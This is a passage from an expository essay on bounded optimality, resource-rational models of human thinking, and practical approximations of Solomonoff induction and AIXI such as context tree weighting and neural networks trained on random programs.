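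For the three procedures above, this *universal program* runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. If the signal comes within ten seconds, the program scores 0.16 on the original machine, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On a machine four times as fast, it scores 0.55, but a builder who used that machine and knew the range of deadlines could write a program that scores 0.58.

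A factor of four is tiny compared with the multiplier of 2ˡ in Levin search, because Levin search has to find a good program, whereas this construction starts with the best program for each known deadline. If those programs are only asymptotically optimal, their own factors multiply the four. The universal program also relies on the signal to stop it. If every second of delay lowers the agent's utility and no signal comes, someone has to supply Simon's device, an aspiration level.

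### Who does the searching

The main objection to all these theories is that finding the best program is usually a harder computation than solving the original problem. Comparing every chess program that fits in eight megabytes, for example, is far beyond any computer. An agent that had to do this before acting would never act. If it searched for only a limited time, it would need to know the best way to limit its search, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on in an endless *regress of deliberation*.

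Bounded optimality is also open to nostalgebraist's argument. Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, the bounded-optimal program can be run, but a builder would still have to search through every feasible strategy to find it.

The usual reply is that somebody else can search for the best program in advance, which spreads the computation over many decisions. The mail sorter's designer needs about a million steps to find the best sequence, which takes a modern computer less than a second. A machine that sorts six letters a minute handles about three million a year, and it uses the result of that search for every one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that builds its own tools. The agent's work includes choosing what to compute and what to keep, and a tool is worth building if the later decisions it supports justify that work.

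For human minds, the designer would have to be evolution or learning. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people "never have to directly solve" the problem of how best to think, because evolution, childhood development and experience have already solved most of it. They don't expect human methods to be perfect, because these processes have limits too.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that this only moves the difficulty. They define the problem evolution would have to solve. Given a set of situations, a set of actions, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible minds, the task is to find a mind in the class whose average score is high enough and whose resource use is low enough. They prove that this is *NP-hard* for minds that trade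 accuracy against effort, use a toolbox of simple rules, or consist of many specialised modules. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof starts from a known hard problem called *exact cover by 3-sets*. Given a collection of groups of three people, we have to choose some that include everybody exactly once. With six people and the groups {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the answer is the first and last groups. With hundreds of people, no known method is fast in every case. Rich and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a question about which mind to evolve, so a fast way to answer that question would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle. Accepting an adequate mind doesn't make the problem easier. *Naturalism,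 tractability and the adaptive toolbox* reports that adapting a toolbox of simple rules takes astronomical resources even if the result only has to be minimally rational.

A classically rational mind, by contrast, is easy to evolve. A short program can list every action, evaluate each one and take the best, so evolution only needs to find that program. But the program would take far too long to run in a complicated world. One can make the program easy to find or quick to run, but the theorem shows that doing both is hard in general.

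Evolution may still have succeeded despite these results. NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every possible set of situations, but our ancestors lived in only one world, and Rich and colleagues suspect that this world is "friendly" to minds that evolve in it. Their results do undermine the inference that somebody must have done the search because the theory requires it. A builder can avoid this inference by checking, as the mail sorter's designer did, whether the search for a program succeeded.

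### Why approximation does not make a hard problem easy

Approximation may not help, though another common reply is that real minds and machines only approximate the best answer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij show this in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, using the example of finding the *most probable explanation*, the combination of true and false hypotheses with the highest probability given the evidence. A doctor who considers 100 possible conditions faces 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Finding the best one is NP-hard. So is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability exceeds any fixed threshold between 0 and 1.

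Researchers often find that their approximate algorithms run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues attribute this to easy inputs. Suppose the 100 hypotheses form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before, and each piece of evidence bears on a single hypothesis. We can then work along the chain, keeping at each step only the best combination that ends in "true" and the best that ends in "false". This takes about 400 comparisons and gives the exact answer. Without such structure, accepting a less accurate answer would not make the problem tractable.

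Psychologists can't escape the difficulty by changing what they claim about the mind, either. Some say that people use shortcuts to compute a function that is too hard to compute exactly. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) argues that this doesn't explain how people compute it, and recommends revising the account of what they compute. Others say only that people behave *as if* they computed the function. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2018) examines five versions of this reply and concludes that none avoids the problem.

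A builder who needs a fast program should likewise look for structure in the data, such as dependencies that form a chain.

### How many times to think before choosing

Psychologists have used bounded optimality to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths call their version *resource-rational analysis*. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum call a similar approach computational rationality, and Thomas Icard calls his boundedly rational analysis. For a single decision, the best method h is the one that maximises

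expected value of the result of using h − expected cost of the time and effort that h takes.

The deduction is what the person could have gained by spending the same time and effort on something else. *Bounded optimality* didn't need this deduction because it scored a program over its whole life. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent proposals for aligning AI systems with human interests use this idea because the people these systems are meant to serve have limited cognitive abilities.

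The best-known application is to *probability matching*, a habit that looks irrational. If one of two buttons pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, people tend to press the first about 70 per cent of the time. They would then be right 58 per cent of the time, whereas they would be right 70 per cent of the time if they always pressed the first button. Edward Vul and colleagues suggested in 2014 that people decide by imagining outcomes. Someone who imagines a single outcome before each press will imagine the first button paying out on about 70 per cent of presses, and so will press it about that often.

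Imagining more outcomes improves each decision but leaves time for fewer decisions. We can calculate the best compromise in a simple case. Suppose exactly one of two options is right each time, and the person's probability that it is the first is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The person takes one second to imagine each outcome, then chooses the option that is right in most of them.

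| Outcomes imagined | Chance of being right | Right choices per hour if acting takes 2 seconds | If acting takes 10 seconds | If acting takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 0.500 | 900 | 180 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 800 | 218 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 504 | 194 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 367 | 171 | 39.6 |

Even a person who imagined outcomes forever would be right only 75 per cent of the time, so imagining one outcome provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. In this version, imagining one outcome is best when acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as imagining. Lieder and Griffiths summarise Vul's result differently, saying that one outcome is best when acting takes at most three times as long. Under the assumptions above, three is the ratio at which imagining one outcome starts to beat guessing. In both versions, very few imagined outcomes are enough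 unless a mistake is serious.

This theory predicts that people will match probabilities less when more is at stake. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which larger payments moved people towards always choosing the better option, but this result would also fit any other theory in which people try harder for more money.

A more demanding test was whether people use a method that nobody had described before. People chose between bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew the probability of each colour but had to click to reveal each payoff. A computer searched for the best way to choose when clicks were costly, the stakes were low and one colour was much more likely than the others. The method it found was to reveal only the payoffs for the most likely colour, one bet at a time, and accept the first bet whose payoff was high enough. A follow-up experiment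 confirmed that people use this method for the kind of problem where it is optimal.

People don't always perform so well. In a set of planning tasks, they scored about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but matched the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. In some tests of perception, they gathered more evidence than was worthwhile.

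### The charge of fitting the costs afterwards

Critics can object that such a theory can explain anything. If people's behaviour differs from the optimum, a researcher can assume another limit that makes it optimal. The published procedure for resource-rational analysis makes this easy, because its last step is to refine the assumptions about people's limits when the predictions fail, and then start again. In the example above, someone who imagined one outcome before acting would be optimal at any ratio of acting time to imagining time from 3 to 39, so a researcher who was free to choose the ratio could easily fit their behaviour.

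The charge is fair when researchers infer the costs from the same behaviour the theory is meant to explain. It is weaker when they measure the costs separately or use the fitted theory to predict something new, as with the bets. Lieder and Griffiths also claim less than critics sometimes assume. They present their analysis as a way to generate precise hypotheses, not as a finished standard for judging people, and they think it is too early to say how resource-rational people are.

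Even as a method, it can narrow the search too much. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, argues that researchers who assume people approximate the correct statistical answer consider only some of the possible models of the mind. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) shows how detailed these assumptions can become. It models people as searching for programs that reproduce the sequences they see. Limited memory forces a tradeoff between a program's length and the errors in its reproduction, and a separate limit restricts how thoroughly people search. This resembles Solomonoff's account of learning with limits on memory and search added, and a researcher has to justify both.

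### Which limits to hold fixed

Carr argued that only ideal standards avoid an arbitrary choice about which human limits to excuse. Poor memory seems to excuse a mistake and wishful thinking doesn't, though both are limits of the human mind. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, answers that we should hold fixed a person's *cognitive architecture*, the parts of the mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of working memory but not a particular lapse, such as forgetting a birthday. It also excludes wishful thinking, because a person with the same architecture can reason differently. Thorstad grants that the boundary may be blurred, but points out that we accept other useful distinctions that are blurred, such as between culpable and innocent ignorance.

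This answer also applies to machines. A builder who has already bought a computer should treat its memory and speed as fixed, but one who is still deciding what to buy has to choose the machine and the program together. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality assumes that the machine is given.

Thorstad also claims that we should judge how limited thinkers inquire as well as what they end up believing. He argues that simple rules are often the rational way to inquire, because they save effort and sometimes predict better than complicated ones, and that whether a rule is rational depends on the environment. He adds that some apparent mistakes, such as probability matching, may come from the best method available.

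He also distinguishes two kinds of ideal. One is the most perfect state a human could reach, and the other is a standard for judging particular beliefs or methods, such as "use the most accurate method you have". Someone who searched their whole memory before identifying a distant tree might come close to the first kind. A person in a hurry who relied on one remembered example would be as far from it as possible, yet might have made the best use of their time. The second kind can explain this because it ranks the methods that are available. For a builder, bounded optimality is an ideal of the second kind.

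### The environments that the theory leaves out

Bounded optimality rightly compares programs, since a builder has to choose one. But the comparison requires a probability for each environment, which the definition takes as given. Without these probabilities, we can't use the theory to tell whether the 5-second procedure is better than the 7-second one, and the no-free-lunch theorems give a general reason to expect this limitation.

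The calculation about imagined outcomes also relied on such an assumption, that every probability between 0 and 1 was equally common. If the evidence instead always favoured one option by 90 to 10, a person who takes two seconds to act would make 984 right choices an hour by imagining one outcome, compared with 900 by guessing.

One could use Solomonoff's weights over all computable environments as the missing distribution, but the ranking of programs would then be uncomputable and, like the weights, depend on the choice of universal machine. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid specifying a distribution by requiring only that an agent learn in the long run, but this guarantees nothing about the first ten years.

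Learning the decision procedures from examples is more practical, and Russell and Subramanian prove that the mail sorter's designer can do this. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the finished program scores at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 less than the best possible program. For some kinds of procedure, the number of examples needed grows only moderately with the accuracy required. The proof assumes nothing about how postcodes relate to handwriting.

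This method assumes that future letters will resemble past ones. That is reasonable for a mail sorter, and a few weeks of records would also show how often letters arrive. Russell and Subramanian consider the assumption too restrictive for agents in general, because an agent that learns may change the situations it later meets. If a program will face tasks that nobody has recorded, its builder must decide which environments to prepare for before using bounded optimality to rank programs.

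## Learning algorithms built or explained by appeal to the ideal

Some researchers have tried to prepare programs for unfamiliar environments by simplifying Solomonoff induction or AIXI until it could run. Others have used the ideal to explain why neural networks, which nobody derived from it, learn so well. Both kinds of work bear on nostalgebraist's claim that practical methods usually come before the ideal.

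### Averaging more trees than anyone could list

Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published *context tree weighting* in 1995 as a method of data compression. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, count it among the approximations of Solomonoff induction. The method is a mixture of context trees, predictors that use only the most recent bits. A context tree looks at the last bit, then perhaps at the one before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it predicts a 1 with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), a slight variation on Laplace's rule.

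If the trees can use at most the one previous bit, there are only two. One doesn't use it and keeps a single count, and the other keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Suppose each tree starts with a weight of one half, the data are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and we treat the bit before the first as a 0.

| Bits seen | Probability of the data, tree that ignores the past | Probability of the data, tree that looks back one bit | Weight on the tree that looks back | Mixture's probability for the correct next bit |
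|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.0234 | 0.141 | 0.857 | 0.786 |
| 8 | 0.00107 | 0.0748 | 0.986 | 0.894 |

After eight bits the mixture has lost 4.7 bits in total, compared with 3.7 for the better tree and 9.9 for the other.

With a limit of two bits there are five trees. One doesn't split at all, and the other four split into two branches, each of which may or may not split again. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives a rule for averaging all five without listing them, working upwards from the leaves. The probability at each branching point is half the probability from that point's own counts, plus half the product of the probabilities from its two branches. Each branch's probability is already an average of two options, so a single multiplication covers all four combinations, just as (A + B) × (C + D) equals AC + AD + BC + BD.

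Each further level squares the number of trees and adds one. There are 26 trees at depth three and 677 at depth four, and at depth 24 the number of trees has nearly three million digits. But a new bit affects only the counts along one path, so the program updates only 25 points in the tree. The larger pool also adds little to the bound on regret. The tree that looks back one bit starts with a weight of one half when the maximum depth is one and one eighth when the maximum is 24, so the bound rises from one bit to three.

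In the earlier examples, widening a mixture meant running more predictors. Context tree weighting avoids this because the predictors in its mixture share parts. Bayesian theory supplies the average and the regret bound, but the saving in computation comes from the structure of trees, which Solomonoff's mixture of arbitrary programs lacks. The restriction to trees also limits what the method can learn. A short program can print the binary digits of pi, but as far as anyone knows, the previous 24 digits don't help predict the next one. Context tree weighting would therefore lose about one bit per digit forever, while Solomonoff's predictor would soon lose almost nothing.

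### Planning with context trees

In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent that, unlike AIXItl, runs on an ordinary computer. It uses context trees to predict the observations and rewards that follow its actions. Before each action, the agent simulates many possible futures by sampling from these predictions. In the simulations it favours actions that have done well so far, but it also tries those it has rarely chosen. It then takes the action with the highest average simulated reward and updates the trees with the result.

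Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, a few similar problems and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. With enough experience, the agent played the small games optimally or nearly so. In Pac-Man it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a pill that made them vulnerable.

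This algorithm is derived from the ideal, and it works. AIXI supplied the plan to maximise expected reward under a mixture that favours simpler environments. But context trees came from data compression, and the method of simulating futures came from programs that play Go. Veness and colleagues also couldn't have worked out from AIXI which games the agent would master, because that depends partly on what context trees can represent. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it. A context tree can represent this habit because the opponent's move depends only on the previous round. No tree of practical depth could represent an opponent who reacted to something that happened a thousand rounds ago.

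Planning also makes an imperfect predictor riskier to use. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that a planner tends to choose actions whose results the predictor overestimates. He compares the situations an agent reaches when it plans with those in its training data. Suppose total reward is between 0 and 1, the predictor's expected loss in training was 0.01 bits above the ideal mixture's, and the planner reaches no situation more than ten times as often as it occurred in the training data. The predictor's estimate of total reward then differs from the mixture's by at most 0.19. If the planner tries something that never occurred in training, low training loss gives no assurance about the result.

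### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff's predictor more directly. They generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and recorded up to 256 symbols of output. They then trained neural networks to predict each symbol from those before it. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

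A network that minimises its average log loss on such data must make the same forecasts as the mixture that generated them. If four fifths of the training sequences that begin with 0101 continue with a 0, the best forecast after 0101 gives 0 a probability of 0.8. The mixture gives the same probability, because it weights each random program by how often it appears. The computationally demanding averaging thus happens during training, and the finished network forecasts quickly.

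To test whether networks can learn to imitate a mixture, Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained some on data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the exact ideal. The largest transformers and the largest LSTMs, an older network design, matched its performance on sequences of 256 bits. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, although context tree weighting works at any length. So the transformers had matched the ideal's forecasts without learning a procedure that works in general.

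The ideal cannot be computed for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a loose upper limit on the ideal's loss, calculated from shortened versions of the programs. All the networks had a loss below this limit, and larger ones did better. The researchers then tested the trained networks on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers improved most, but the gain in accuracy was small. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff's universality, and that their random programs may not resemble the tasks people care about.

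They also prove that a builder can favour some programs over others without losing universality, as long as the sampling distribution is computable, gives every finite program a positive probability and doesn't concentrate on any single infinite one. They used this result to make interesting programs 137 times as common in their data. The theorem allows countless other choices, so somebody still has to decide which programs are interesting.

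Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replaced random programs with random neural networks. He fed noise through a network with random weights, fed some of the output through another, and so on, then trained a transformer on the results. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and in some cases better than a model that counts what follows the last few characters. Larger transformers did better. Transformers pre-trained this way also learned faster from real data, including ordinary text and code, and generalised better. On some artificial tests, however, the transformer did worse than the counting model, although Bloem had designed those tests so that a better solution existed.

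Training always leaves some error, and Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, named its effects as an open problem. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this error can worsen predictions. If a predictor's expected total loss is within 0.01 bits of the mixture's, its extra squared error, averaged over environments according to the prior, is at most 0.007. But the errors can all fall in one rare environment. If that environment's sequence begins in a way that has a one-in-a-million probability under the mixture, the predictor could assign a probability of one half to each of the next 10,000 bits, and its average loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits.

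A trained network can therefore score well on average and still fail completely on a task that matters to the builder. Li and Teng propose including more of that task in training. If a tenth of the training data comes from an important family of tasks, the bound for that family depends on that one-tenth share, however rare the family was before. They also show that changing the universal machine can multiply the effect of training error in their bound by 4ᶜ, where c is the largest difference in program length between the two machines. A difference of 20 bits gives a factor of about a trillion. So results that extend Solomonoff's theory to trained networks give the builder a reason to decide in advance which tasks matter.

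### Compression as a test

A predictor can also compress data, because an outcome to which it assigns probability p can be recorded in about −log₂(p) bits. Hutter used this connection to base a contest on his theory. The Hutter Prize rewards whoever losslessly compresses one gigabyte of Wikipedia text into the smallest file within limits on computation. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry is a variant of CMIX, which combines the forecasts of many neural networks. Solomonoff's theory inspired the contest and supports combining predictors, but it doesn't identify which networks predict English well.

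The contest in turn inspired *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which describes its method as an attempt to approximate the best possible compressor. Each puzzle it tackles requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each puzzle, the method trains a new network with about 76,000 adjustable numbers and searches for the shortest description of the grids that the network can produce. It solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of the ARC-AGI test without training on any other puzzles. This is better evidence for the ideal's usefulness than an explanation invented afterwards, because the aim of shortening the description came first. But the network's design also included knowledge about the puzzles, such as that swapping colours usually leaves the rule unchanged. Without this knowledge, the network would have had much more to learn.

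### Do neural networks favour short programs?

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so they could fit the examples and still get everything else wrong. One explanation for why they usually don't is that they are biased toward simple functions, as Solomonoff's predictor is. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests this with functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

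Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random many times and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas none would have come up twice if all functions were equally likely. The probability of a function was roughly 2^(−K), where K is a measure of complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated pieces. A function ten bits more complex was therefore about a thousand times less likely. There are about a thousand times as many functions at that complexity, so the preference for simple functions is just strong enough to offset the greater number of complex ones.

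They combined these probabilities with an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the training examples, and accurately predicted which functions networks would learn through ordinary training. They also weakened the preference by making the random weights larger. These networks did worse on simple target functions, and no network did well on very complex ones. This is good evidence that the preference matters, because changing it changed how well the networks learned.

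Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant but objects to the link with Solomonoff. The experiment shows that certain networks have a bias similar to that of one popular compression method. Since every predictor favours some kind of simplicity, he thinks that calling this bias a stand-in for a universal one adds nothing and doesn't establish which data the bias suits. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that even excellent compression doesn't show that a network weights programs by their length.

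Mingard and colleagues report similar results with measures other than Lempel-Ziv compression, so the pattern does not depend on that measure alone. But several computable measures can all miss the same short programs. The parity function, which answers yes when an odd number of its inputs are yes, has a very short program, yet networks often fail to learn it from a sample of the inputs. Changing any single input reverses its answer, and in 2023 Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers favour functions whose answers rarely change when one input changes. By that standard parity is as complex as a function can be. A builder who expected networks to favour short programs would wrongly expect them to learn parity easily.

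Another group used a measure designed to detect short programs rather than repetition. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* applies this measure to the weights of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and reports that it tracked their progress in training more closely than a statistical measure did. That supports a link between learning and compression, but success on training examples doesn't show that a network will do well on new ones.

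In 2024, Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock hypothesized that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method, and they discussed evidence for and against this. Any computable method counts as an approximation for some universal machine, so the hypothesis can be tested only after someone fixes the machine and a measure of closeness.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson relies on a more modest theorem. Before seeing any data, choose a code that gives each possible hypothesis a description, with no description the beginning of another. Then collect n independent examples. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, every hypothesis with a description of L bits has an error rate on new examples of at most

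its error rate in training + √((L × ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n).

If a trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, this margin is 19 percentage points with 100,000 examples and 6 with a million. The bound gives a guarantee after a finite amount of data, and a builder can calculate it because it works with any description in the chosen code, not only the shortest. This makes it more useful than most results about the ideal. But the bound holds for any code chosen in advance, including one that gives the shortest descriptions to bizarre hypotheses, and the margin will be small only if the code suits the problem.

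### What the no-free-lunch theorems forbid

The *no-free-lunch theorems* are the usual argument that no learner suits every problem. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that every learner has the same error rate on inputs it hasn't seen, if we average equally over all possible target functions. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible inputs and 256 possible yes-or-no functions. After a learner has seen six inputs, four functions still fit, one for each way of answering the last two. A learner that answers yes to both will be right twice for one of these functions, once for two of them and never for the fourth, which averages one out of two. Any other pair of answers has the same average. Under log loss, learners do differ, and one that always forecasts 0.5 has the lowest average loss.

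Under the theorem, we can claim that one learner is better than another only if we assume that some functions are likelier or matter more. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that an equally weighted average over all functions is irrelevant to real problems. In any given language, fewer than one function in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the full list of its answers, so the average consists almost entirely of functions with no pattern to learn. Real data have much more structure, and the researchers argue that neural networks share a bias toward it. In one experiment, networks designed for images also learned to compress data from unrelated fields. They conclude that a single learner can serve many fields that once seemed to need separate ones.

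Bloem explicitly assumes that the data come from some class of programs fed random bits, so that the regret bound for a mixture over that class applies. The class can be very broad, such as all programs that run in polynomial time.

In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove another version of the theorem, which doesn't average over functions. For any learner that sees fewer than half the possible inputs, there is a problem that some other learner solves perfectly, but on which this one has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting an eighth or more of new cases wrong. Pointing out that most functions have no pattern doesn't answer this version, because it needs only one bad problem for each learner. The bad problems needn't be complicated either, since the sequence that defeats a predictor in Putnam's construction has a program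 only slightly longer than the predictor's own. The remaining defence is that such sequences seldom arise in practice, which is a claim about the world that a builder can check only against data.

### Widen the class or study the bias

Defenders of universality advise a builder to include more hypotheses and give simpler ones more weight. Sterkenburg advises thinking hard about which bias a learner has and which data that bias suits. Wilson combines parts of both views by recommending a very flexible model that mildly prefers simple solutions, rather than a model that rules out complicated ones.

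Widening the hypothesis class is clearly good advice when it takes little extra computation. For alternating data, going from two context trees to so many that their number has three million digits adds at most two bits to the bound on regret against the better of the original two, and 23 updates for each new bit of data. Widening is much less attractive when the extra hypotheses take computing time from better ones. A wide class also can't by itself explain why neural networks succeed. The networks that Mingard and colleagues compared could all represent an enormous range of functions, and their performance differed because of how strongly they were biased toward simple ones. On present evidence, a builder who already has a flexible model will usually learn more from studying its bias than from adding hypotheses.

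Broad training doesn't always produce broad ability either. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images and sound in various combinations. The models could handle several kinds of data at once, but they generally did poorly on a kind they hadn't trained on. This suggests that at this scale most of what a network learns is specific to its data. The researchers contrast their models with much larger ones, which transfer better. Their result is compatible with that of Goldblum and colleagues, whose networks could train on each new field.

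An experiment could help settle the matter. A builder could keep the model, the real data and the total computation fixed, replace part of the training on real data with training on random programs, and repeat this with programs from several very different languages. If the replacement improved forecasts on new kinds of real data by about the same amount for every language, that would favour widening the class. If only some languages helped, or if random data with simple repetition and no real computation helped just as much, the benefit would come from a particular bias, and the builder would do better to identify it.
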